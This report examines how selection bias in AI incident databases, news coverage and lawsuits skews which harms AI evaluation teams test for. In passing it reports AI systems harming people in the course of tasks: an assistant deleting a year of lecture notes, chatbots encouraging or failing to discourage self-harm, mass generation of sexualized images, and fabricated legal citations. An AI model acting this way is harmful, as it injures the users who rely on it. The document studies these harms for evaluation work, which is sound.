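# Incident reporting bias and the choice of harms that AI evaluations cover

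## Incident records and the choices an evaluation team makes

An AI evaluation tests how an AI system behaves, such as whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or whether a coding agent deletes files that its user wanted to keep. Developers evaluate their own systems, and outside testers and regulators run evaluations too. None of them can test for everything, so many use incident databases to decide what to test. These are public catalogues of cases of alleged harm by AI systems. The entries come mostly from news stories, with some from lawsuits, official filings and social media, and some kinds of harm are far more likely to be recorded than others. A team that treats the number of entries as a measure of how often a harm happens can end up testing extensively for a rare problem while barely testing for a common one.

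A team that can run 60 tests has to decide which harms and failure mechanisms to test (its coverage), and then what share of tests, money or attention each harm gets (the harm's weight). The whole set of tests is the team's evaluation portfolio. Seeding means using incident records to choose the categories, scenarios or weights in that portfolio.

How much bias in incident records matters depends on how the team uses them. If the team is looking for harms it had not thought of, one well-documented case is enough, and it hardly matters whether that case is typical. A single case can also be enough to rebuild a scenario as a test, if the record includes details about the setting, the people and the order of events. Bias matters much more when the team uses the number of records to decide how much effort each harm gets. A team that gives fraud twice the effort of medical errors because fraud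 has twice the records is assuming that both harms had about the same chance of being recorded.

*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020), which introduced the best-known incident database, deals mostly with discovery and scenarios. McGregor imagines an engineer who is building image recognition for a self-driving car and finds a case from China in which a woman was publicly shamed for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus. McGregor concludes that safety tests must include such cases, but gives no rule for how many tests they deserve. McGregor also hopes researchers will track how the rate of incidents in areas such as policing changes over time, which requires much more from the records than finding scenarios does. The paper uses the number of articles about an incident as a proxy for public interest, since the most heavily covered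 incidents tend to be more damaging, more sensational, or both.

### The main databases

Contributors to McGregor's AI Incident Database (AIID) submit reports, usually news articles, and editors group all the reports about one event under a single incident ID. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident for editors as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Before creating a record, an editor has to find a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm, and adequate evidence.

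The AIID defines near harm narrowly. An event qualifies if a robot starts moving dangerously and a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. The database therefore contains few failures that built-in safeguards catch. Weaknesses that researchers have demonstrated but that have hurt nobody go into a separate class called "issues". Editors also normally exclude benchmark failures, errors that occur only in testing, and aggregate claims that they cannot break down into identifiable events.

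The AI Incident Database (AIID) held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). It had grown by 21 September, when its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed an incident numbered 1697. The numbers run a little ahead of the true count because editors retire duplicates.

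The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a much larger and more automated collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). A news-monitoring service supplies clusters of articles about AI, and language models classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident.

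AIM's entries from November 2026 illustrate the line between incidents and hazards. When a law professor's AI assistant deleted a year of lecture notes, AIM classed the event as an incident, even though the professor got the files back. It classed a German official's forecast that AI would eliminate 800,000 jobs over 15 years as a hazard. The AIID's rules would normally exclude the forecast. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, planned to bring the AIID's "issues" into line with the OECD's "hazards", but the October 2026 guide still uses "issues". An evaluation team that relies on incidents alone will mostly miss weaknesses that have so far appeared only in a laboratory.

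AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring 2026. By 10 November the live page, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, showed a combined total of about 18,935. AIM has several times as many incidents as the AIID, but it does not necessarily cover several times as much harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases linking chatbots to suicide or self-harm in 2025 and got 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general stories that combined several cases, three individual cases remained. Some duplicates arise because an article that appears more than four days after an event is likely to become a separate entry.

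A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository (for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), differs in scope from the other two because it includes public controversies and algorithms that are not usually considered AI. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became a public resource, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. AIAAIC is particularly interested in demonstrable harm and in cases where secrecy about a system fed a backlash, according to its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*. An undated post, beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, quotes the repository's own figure of more than 1,000 entries. An evaluation team using the repository has to check whether each entry describes actual harm or only a controversy.

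The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label incidents reported in the AIID by risk, cause and severity, and adds no cases of its own. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it has labeled 1,600 incidents. The severity labels cover 13 types of harm at five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* acknowledges that, because the labels rate incidents one at a time, they do not capture harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers. The labels make the AIID much easier to search, but a team that finds the same pattern in the AIID and the tracker does not have independent confirmation, because both contain the same cases. Agreement between the AIID and AIM is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two probably draw on many of the same news sources.

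### Six filters between a harm and a record

Daniel Atherton, who edits the AIID, told Time that all the world's reporting amounts to "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms". Mengesha and colleagues explain this gap with six filters that a harm must pass before it is recorded.

| Filter | What has to happen | An invented case that stops here |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone could notice it | A job applicant never learns that a ranking model discarded the application |
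| Attribution | Someone recognises an AI failure | A customer refused a loan blames the branch manager |
| Recording | Someone creates a record, and it survives | A user deletes the chat that contained the bad advice |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches a person who reports it | A hospital writes up an error for internal use only |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | A local paper runs the story and no contributor sees it |
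| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | A survey finds a pattern of harm but identifies no event |

Mengesha and colleagues give two examples of harms that pass all six easily. In one, an American chatbot's shocking output spreads on social media until the company issues a statement. In the other, a regulator investigates a fatal crash involving an autonomous vehicle. Algorithmic bias that comes to light through a lawsuit has a middling chance of passing. They place a credit-scoring model near the bottom. It penalises people in certain postcodes, in a country where English is not the main language. No claimant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the pattern. These rankings are informed judgments without probabilities attached, but they agree with what is known about how the databases collect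 their material.

The capture filter can also move for reasons that have nothing to do with harm. Between May and July 2026 the AIID added 148 incident IDs, at least 15 of them about manipulated media in Kosovo. In Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, the explanation is that election coverage had prompted a deliberate search back through Kosovo's local press. The events had already happened, some of them months before. Atherton warns readers against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs in a country. Had the same editor spent those weeks on the press of another small country, the map would look different. (How newsrooms and contributors shape the record more generally is a subject in itself.)

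The chances of passing successive filters multiply. Suppose a harm has an 89% chance of passing each of the six filters, given that it has passed the earlier ones. Its chance of passing all six is 0.89⁶, or about 50%. A harm with a 32% chance at each filter has about a 0.1% chance of passing all six. A slightly less than threefold difference at each filter therefore becomes a nearly five-hundredfold difference across all six.

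### What a count of records measures

The chance that a harmful event ends up as an incident record is its reporting probability. Two other quantities also drive the count. Exposure is the amount of use, or the number of people or decisions, in which the harm could occur, and the harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes all three. If each event produces at most one record, the relation is

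**expected records = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability**

The first two terms multiplied give the number of harmful events. The last term gives the fraction of those events that anyone can find in a database. An invented example with two harms shows how badly the database count can mislead.

| | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1 million uses | 100 million uses |
| Harm rate | 1 in 10,000 uses | 1 in 10,000 uses |
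| Harmful events | 100 | 10,000 |
| Reporting probability | 50% | 0.1% |
| Expected records | 50 | 10 |

Harm A has five times as many records as harm B, yet B happens a hundred times as often. If the team divides its 60 tests in proportion to records, A gets 50 and B gets 10. If it divides them in proportion to events, A gets less than one. The order changes because A is far more likely to be reported than B. With everything else held fixed, B would need a reporting probability of 0.5% to have as many records as A, and at any lower probability it would have fewer, despite being more common.

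Even a perfect count of events would not determine how much weight each harm should get. Someone trying to reduce total harm has reason to worry more about B, but someone deciding whether a single use is safe does not, because the two harms have the same rate per use. Severity also matters. If each A is a death and each B is a lost afternoon, the team may, by luck, have been about right to run 50 tests for A.

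In this example, both harms appear in the records, so a team can at least use the records to identify which harms to cover. A harm can be missing from the records if it has fewer events or a lower chance of being reported. A harm with 1,000 events and the same 0.1% reporting probability as B would produce one record on average. If the events reach the database independently, there is a 37% chance that it contains no record of that harm. A team that draws its initial categories only from the database would then have no reason to test for it.

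Real databases also break the assumption of one record per event. AIM's four-day window can split one event into several entries, while the AIID often groups many events under one incident ID. One ID covers the reported wrongful banning of more than 8,000 users by the automated moderation system of Discord, a chat platform, and another covers a delivery robot that hit a bus shelter in Chicago. Paeth and colleagues describe the same difficulty with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families. Editors could reasonably count it as one incident or as one per family, and the totals would differ enormously even though the harm is the same.

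Recorded incidents involving chatbots and self-harm rose while the estimated rate of bad responses per conversation fell. Mengesha and colleagues found two matching AIID incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They also estimated, largely from OpenAI's published usage figures, that American users' conversations with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm roughly tripled, from 4 million to 12 million. Bad responses, in which the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, so the rate per conversation fell by almost half. The estimates are rough because they extend one company's figures to the whole market, and bad responses are a much broader category than the injuries and deaths that tend to make the news. Even so, a team that took the sixfold rise in incidents as a sign that chatbots were handling these conversations worse would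 probably have been wrong, while one that tested less because the rate had fallen would have overlooked more than a million additional bad responses.

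## How news coverage changes which AI harms are counted

Most entries in the AIID and AIM begin as news articles. These cases reach a database editor or a language model only after a journalist has heard about them and a newsroom has decided to publish them. Journalists and newsrooms aren't trying to draw a fair sample of AI harms, and the databases then add distortions of their own.

### From news story to database entry

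At AIM, nearly every step after an article is published is automatic. Event Registry, the news-monitoring service that supplies the articles, processes more than 150,000 a day and groups those about the same occurrence into an "event". About 1,000 events a day have some connection to AI. The OECD uses a small language model to discard events that look irrelevant and a larger one to classify the rest. The models classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. If two of three articles about an injury focus on future dangers, AIM may list the injury as a hazard. Between 10 and 30 events a day end up in AIM (the OECD gives both figures).

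When an event enters AIM, another model summarizes it and fills in the type and severity of the harm. The model uses only three articles, with a preference for outlets that rank highly in their own countries. Facts that come out weeks later may never reach the entry.

The AIID relies on people to submit incidents. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors submit articles they come across in their reading, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation tools to search the foreign press. An editor then checks each submission against the database's rules. In both databases, a harm that no news outlet covers is unlikely to get an entry.

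### What newsrooms pick and what they miss

Newsrooms prefer events that are new, dramatic and easy to blame on AI. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025, and warned that these are not a complete or representative set of AI harms. They argue that news outlets are more likely to publish surprising or controversial events and tend to miss harms that nobody has yet investigated or described clearly.

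People can recognize that AI was involved in a harm without knowing which company's AI it was. In 9.4% of the incidents, Richards and colleagues found no known developer or deployer, and 80% of those cases involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI. In one deepfake scam, a French interior decorator sent $850,000 to people posing as the actor Brad Pitt. The faked selfies made AI's role obvious, whereas a rejected loan application contains no such evidence of AI.

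When reports name a company, it may not be the one whose models an evaluation team needs to test. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Atherton, the AIID editor, says that when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram, reports implicate Meta but do not identify the tools the scammers used. The AI developer is unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023. Incident counts by company are therefore a poor guide to whose models need the most testing.

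Journalists have no single event to report when a harm is slow or diffuse. Simon Mylius, who helped build the MIT tracker, told Booth that misinformation, loss of privacy and the erosion of rights are less obvious in any single incident but add up to significant harm. Very common harms are also underreported, because a newsroom will not write a separate story about each case. In early 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualized images an hour, according to one estimate Booth cites. At that rate, it would produce more images in three hours than there are entries in AIM. Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and providers' own data for harms this widespread.

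### A comparison with causes of death

Nobody has a complete count of AI harms to compare with the news, but deaths are much better documented. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares what Americans die from with what the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News report on. It covers the 12 leading causes of death in 2023, plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism, according to Peter Attia MD's *What really matters for reducing your risk of death*. Together these accounted for about 76% of American deaths. The study used an automated search to look for each cause in the outlets' stories.

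The researchers divided each cause's share of articles by its share of deaths. In the New York Times, the result was 43 for homicide and more than 18,000 for terrorism, according to a chart on the data site Voronoi, while heart disease, stroke and liver disease got far less coverage than their share of deaths. The other two outlets had similar results. The terrorism figure is so high partly because terrorism caused at most one in 18,000 of the deaths.

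Owen Shen, a student in San Diego, compared causes of death with their coverage in the New York Times and the Guardian. He found that homicide's share of coverage was about 31 times its share of deaths, while heart disease's share of coverage was about a tenth of its share of deaths (Nieman Lab, 2019). Each death by homicide therefore received roughly 310 times as much coverage as each death from heart disease. A study by Calvin Isch, a doctoral candidate, also found that American media underplay chronic illness in favour of sensational risks, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*.

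In the methods note *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, Acisu (2025) explains that the Our World in Data team never expected coverage to match deaths exactly. Few people would read a newspaper that reported every heart attack. But heart disease is a leading cause of death and journalists know about it, so the size of the gap is a reason for caution when using news to rank harms. The ratios cannot serve as correction factors for AI because they measure the amount of coverage, whereas a database needs only one article to create a record. The gap in reporting probability could therefore be much smaller than 310-fold.

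### Why coverage can fall while a harm grows

Journalists lose interest in a harm once it stops being new. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's media reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. Some themes gained share over time, some lost it, and others drew attention only intermittently.

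A theme's share of entries can fall even as its count rises. Suppose privacy accounts for 200 of 1,000 entries in one year and 300 of 2,000 in the next. Its count has risen by 50%, but its share has dropped from 20% to 15%. A team that divides its tests by share of coverage would cut its privacy testing even though the number of privacy cases had grown.

Incident counts can also mislead. Booth writes that reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination in the AIID decreased in 2025, while reports of harm from people's interactions with AI rose, including cases of delusions linked to ChatGPT. AI systems may have discriminated less in 2025, or reporters may have shifted their attention to chatbots and deepfakes, and the incident records cannot show which. Atherton warns against letting present harms become "part of the background noise".

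Attention can move away from a technology while exposure to it grows, as happened with self-driving cars. Before 2023, self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often in the AIID. Since then, deepfake video has accounted for more incidents than all three combined. Driverless cars have meanwhile become far more common. Waymo announced 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and more than 200 million in February 2026, in posts that Mengesha and colleagues cite. The cars' smaller share of incidents in the database is not evidence that they have become safer per mile, though they may well have.

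Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, traced earlier shifts by grouping the AIID's reports by topic. Robots and self-driving cars were prominent between 2015 and 2018. Stories about robots then declined sharply, and by 2019 coverage had shifted to systems with wider social effects, such as predictive policing. Generative AI became the main topic after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Chen and colleagues interpret the decline in robot stories as a change in journalists' focus. This is plausible, but they had no independent count of robot accidents to check it against.

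They also found that the AIID took in fewer reports in 2022 because of a limitation in data collection. According to Booth, the database's reports of malicious use of AI have grown eightfold since 2022, with scams and disinformation prominent among them. Unless editors have since added the missing reports, some of that growth is due to the unusually low count in 2022.

A rising count of AI incidents in a news-based database is weak evidence of rising harm unless press interest and collection methods have stayed roughly the same. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a stable bias cancels out. If a database records 1% of events in both years, twice as many events will produce twice as many records. This reasoning depends on a stable bias, and the bias in news-based counts has not been stable. Atherton attributes part of the rise in AIID incidents to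 greater media scrutiny. The OECD replaced AIM's older classification method with language models in November 2024 and has been relabelling earlier entries to make them consistent.

Dividing the number of reported incidents by the total amount of AI news does not remove the effect of news coverage. According to the OECD's AIM page, incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share would fall if newspapers ran more stories about chip companies' profits, even if AI systems were causing just as much harm.

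### Differences between countries and political leanings

The choice of news outlets also changes which harms appear most important. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language articles about AI from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model found 12,385 articles that described negative impacts and sorted those impacts into the seven risk categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of existing risk lists. The model's labels agreed well with human labels on a sample of 300 impacts. For three of the categories, the table gives the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned each one. An article could mention more than one category.

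| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

These differences are small compared with those in the causes-of-death data, and the largest in the table is less than twofold. They still change which category gets the most coverage. Socioeconomic and environmental harm ranks first in American and South African coverage, and malicious use does in the other four countries. Risks from people's interactions with AI, such as relying on it too heavily, got the least coverage overall, at 9.3% of articles.

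In the United States, coverage also varied with the outlet's political leaning. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9% of those from left-wing outlets. Socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 25.7% of right-wing articles and 36.7% of left-wing ones. Centre-right outlets had the highest share of socioeconomic stories, at 40.2%, so the shares did not change steadily from left to right. The right-wing figures are also based on only about 460 articles.

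The two sides also used the same category for different complaints. Right-wing outlets objected that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. A team that decides to test more for discrimination after reading this coverage still has to choose which of these problems to test for.

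Some of the variation between countries may reflect real differences in how people use AI. The sample also has large gaps. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, largely because of paywalls and dead links. They also excluded all articles not in English, which is a serious omission for India and South Africa.

How much coverage a harm appears to get also depends on how researchers draw the categories. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a companion study of 42,853 articles from 27 countries, treats environmental risks as a separate category, which received the least coverage of the six. In the six-country study, environmental harm belongs to the category with the most coverage overall. A team that copied its weights from the six-country study could easily overestimate how much attention the press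 pays to environmental harm.

### Who submits the stories

A small group of people decides which published stories reach the AIID. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the 657 incidents in the AIID in May 2024 and found that the top seven submitters had submitted more than 70% of them. One of the seven was all anonymous submitters counted together. Atherton had submitted 149 incidents, or 23%. Mengesha and colleagues report that by spring 2026, 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the AIID's 5,866 submissions, and an unknown number of anonymous contributors had supplied the rest.

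Experienced submitters probably know the database's rules better than occasional ones, but their interests affect the count. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. They suspected sampling bias might explain the number of police cases, because a small team of database editors had submitted many of the reports.

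The number of reports attached to an incident, which ranges from 1 to 58, is a poor measure of attention, although it was intended as a proxy for interest in the incident. Richards and colleagues found that a single prolific submitter often supplies many of the reports on an incident. One such submitter said they stopped looking when new articles added nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. An incident with 20 reports may have had an unusually diligent submitter, so the count alone doesn't justify giving it 20 times the weight of an incident with one.

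The AIID's reports come almost exclusively from English-language media, according to Richards and colleagues, and Agarwal and Nene found that the most common sources were the Guardian, the Verge and the New York Times. AIAAIC has a similar geographical slant. Of its 905 entries in May 2024, 424 concerned the United States and 21 concerned India, which has about four times as many people. Heavier use of AI in America could explain some of that gap, but hardly all of it.

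### Duplicate and composite entries

AIM tries to catch the duplicates that its four-day window creates by comparing each new event with the ten most similar existing entries and having a language model decide whether they belong together. Many duplicates still get through. Follow-up stories often appear months or years after an event, when a family sues or a newspaper runs a longer analysis, so the harms that the press covers longest tend to produce the most duplicates.

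Duplicates can also distort a trend, and so can composite entries, which combine several cases or describe a general pattern. Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for entries on chatbots and self-harm. They found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but only one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. Entries rose almost tenfold, while cases rose threefold. Even the threefold rise is uncertain with so few cases, but the raw count would have greatly exaggerated it.

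The AIID has fewer duplicates but also contains composite entries. Of its 12 matches for 2025, six were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests that had drawn harmful responses from chatbots, and three were composites. A language model estimated that the entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, almost all of them from two of the composites, one of which drew on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The total therefore depends heavily on whether an analyst counts individual cases, database entries or estimated instances of harm.

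If an evaluation team treats the three safety tests as evidence of harm in the world and builds new tests from them, it is partly copying what earlier testers chose to look for. Reading the entries before counting them is slow, but a single harm usually has only a few dozen records.

### The case for using news anyway

Atherton maintains that news remains one of the best public sources of information on AI harms. The OECD's *AI Incidents* gives a similar reason for starting with the press: many other incidents are not disclosed publicly. European and Californian laws require developers to report only the most serious incidents to the authorities.

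The AIID's attempt to get information from companies supports this defence. Its editors began tagging official responses to incidents in 2023, hoping that developers and deployers would explain what had gone wrong. Richards and colleagues found that only five of the 163 reports tagged by March 2025 were official, proactive responses from a company responsible for the system, and none explained what the company would do differently. The rest were mostly journalists' accounts of how victims, lawmakers and others had reacted, or statements that reporters had extracted from companies.

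Journalists can also investigate harms that a company has reason to keep quiet about. Allaham and colleagues point to reporting on COMPAS, an American algorithm for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, and on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Both harms were spread across many people, and neither had an obvious moment when it became news. Investigative reporting can therefore overcome the bias against slow harms, though it takes time and money that few newsrooms have.

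Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a September 2026 Axios report that leading AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, a problem "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". Parekh writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining episodes in which models had behaved unexpectedly. Without the report, outsiders would have had little idea of the scale. Yet a news-based database might record it as a single entry, and the AIID's rule against aggregate claims might exclude it. An evaluation team that only counted entries could therefore miss behaviour that the news story gives good reason to test for.

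## How lawsuits and company filings select the harms on record

Lawsuits and company filings can reveal AI harms that no journalist has looked for. But many common harms appear in neither, because a harm gets into court papers only if somebody decides that suing is worth the trouble, and into a company's filings only if the company thinks investors would care.

### From injury to lawsuit

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes disputes as developing through naming, blaming and claiming. People name an injury when they recognise that an experience has harmed them. They blame when they hold someone else at fault and believe something could be done about it. They claim when they ask that party for a remedy, and a dispute begins if the party refuses or stalls. For example, shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation used to take for granted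 that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only once they saw this as a problem.

Most injuries drop out during these early steps, before anyone speaks to a lawyer. Felstiner and colleagues therefore suspected that cheaper access to courts would mainly help people who had already recognised an injury and blamed someone for it.

Suppose an insurer's AI system wrongly denies a $400 physiotherapy claim. To sue, the patient has to realise that the denial was a mistake, blame the insurer and find a lawyer, who will probably turn down a $400 case that would take thousands of dollars of work. If she complains enough, the insurer may pay her the $400 on condition that she keeps quiet. Either way, no court has a record of it. If the system does the same to 10,000 patients, they lose $4 million in total, and there may still be no record.

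A class action, in which one lawsuit covers many people with the same complaint, can make small losses worth suing over. Facebook settled one such case, over privacy in Illinois, for $650 million. A class action still counts as one lawsuit, even if it has a million victims.

Some victims have nobody they can usefully sue. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) points out that American law largely shields platforms from liability for what third parties post. A person who loses money to a deepfake advertisement on Facebook therefore has little hope of recovering it from Facebook, and may never find the scammer. Disinformation and other harms to the public rarely give any one person grounds to sue.

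### Which lawsuits reach trial

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes. In their model, each side estimates the chance that the plaintiff would win. The case goes to trial if

**plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate > (cost of trial − cost of settling) ÷ damages**

where the costs are those of both sides together. Take a case with $1 million at stake, in which a trial would cost the two sides $300,000 and a settlement $100,000. The threshold is 0.2, or 20 percentage points. If the plaintiff sees a 60% chance of winning and the defendant puts it at 30%, no settlement would satisfy both and they go to trial. If the defendant puts it at 55%, they settle. The two sides are most likely to disagree this much when the facts lie close to the legal line, so clear-cut cases tend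 to settle and doubtful ones tend to go to trial.

Priest and Klein also predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs would win about half of trials. In *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee found only modest support for that prediction but much evidence that tried cases are unrepresentative. If AI lawsuits follow the same pattern, a team that waits for verdicts before it builds tests will miss many of the cases where the company was most clearly at fault.

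### How many injured patients make a claim

Medicine is one of the few fields where we can measure how lawsuits narrow the harms on record, because hospitals keep records on patients whether or not they complain. In two American studies, reviewers read thousands of these records, judged which patients negligence had injured, and then checked who had made a malpractice claim. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) studied New York. *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert, Thomas and colleagues, 2000) covered two states with fewer lawsuits.

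| | New York, 1984 | Utah and Colorado, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent injuries in the sample | 280 | 161 |
| Claims that followed those injuries | 8 | 4 |
| Estimated chance of a claim after a negligent injury | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Negligent injuries statewide for every claim | 7.6 | 5.1 in Utah, 6.7 in Colorado |

Only about 1.5% of negligently injured patients in New York filed claims. The last row, with 7.6 negligent injuries for every claim, could be misread as showing that about 13% did, but most of the claims came from patients whose records showed no negligent injury. In Utah and Colorado, 14 of the 18 claims in the sample involved no negligence that the reviewers could find, and 10 involved no injury from treatment. Anyone who studied only the claims would have missed nearly all the negligent injuries and mostly examined other kinds of cases.

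The percentages are based on a handful of claims, and the reviewers may have missed negligence that doctors left out of their notes. Still, the two studies agree closely. They also show that a more severe injury raises the chance of a claim less than one might expect. In Utah and Colorado, the chance rose only to 3.8% when the injury caused significant or major disability.

The patients who sued were also unrepresentative of those injured by negligence. Studdert and colleagues compared Colorado patients who had sued with those who had suffered negligent injuries but had not sued. Those who had not sued had seven times the odds of being 75 or older and about six times the odds of having only a minor disability. They were also more likely to be on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. AI harms may have a very different claim rate, so an evaluation team cannot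 estimate their number by multiplying AI lawsuits by 50. But it should expect lawsuits to underrepresent harms to old or poor people, and to include some cases in which the AI system was not at fault.

### Fabricated citations in court papers

When generative AI makes up material in legal filings, typically citations to cases that do not exist, courts document it unusually thoroughly. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of legal decisions about such material. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

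Fake citations in court filings get on record without going through most of the steps where other harms drop out. A judge or an opposing lawyer can look up a citation and find that the case does not exist. The judge, whose time has been wasted, can then describe the fake citation in a public decision. Nobody has to find a lawyer or decide whether a claim is worth the cost.

Even so, the database is incomplete. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on made-up material, and acknowledges that the full number of fakes must be larger. Invented cases that lawyers catch before filing go unrecorded. That may happen often, since UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in AI legal research tools. Coverage is best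 in the United States, where court information is easier to get. Even there, one system holds the federal courts' filings, but the vast majority of cases are filed in state courts. According to Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), a separate British tracker had reached 100 cases by October 2026, including suspected as well as confirmed ones.

Charlotin's total of AI hallucination cases rose from 149 in June 2025 to 690 that December. In *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), eDiscovery Today doubted that better detection explained the rise, because it should also have turned up more cases from earlier years. The trend seemed to reverse in 2026, when Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better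 AI models and tools.

The decline may be smaller than it looks. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025. Unless the last two weeks of that year were unusually busy, Charlotin found many of the older cases after the year had ended. The counts for the most recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

Other legal errors are much harder to spot because briefs that contain them can look like ordinary legal writing. Hicks describes research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up, dropped strong arguments, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A team that bases its legal tests on court decisions will probably write many tests for fake citations and few for bad advice, even as models get better at avoiding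 fake citations.

### Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

A suicide is more likely than most harms to get through the early steps toward a lawsuit. Relatives cannot overlook a death, they may find the conversations on a phone, and the damages are large enough to interest a lawyer. The press then covers the case heavily. These cases are still few compared with the millions of conversations people have with chatbots about self-harm each year.

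*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) reports that a Lebanese father's suit over his 15-year-old son's suicide is one of 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. Lawsuits against the company also allege harms other than death, so the 33 suits should not be counted as 33 deaths. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, described one death and harm to other people's mental health when it announced three suits against OpenAI in October.

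The number of lawsuits also depends on how lawyers organise them. On 14 October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI in eight separate courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states shared lawyers and that large passages of the complaints were identical. But state suits help people who study harm, because an attorney general can sue over injuries to people who would never have sued for themselves.

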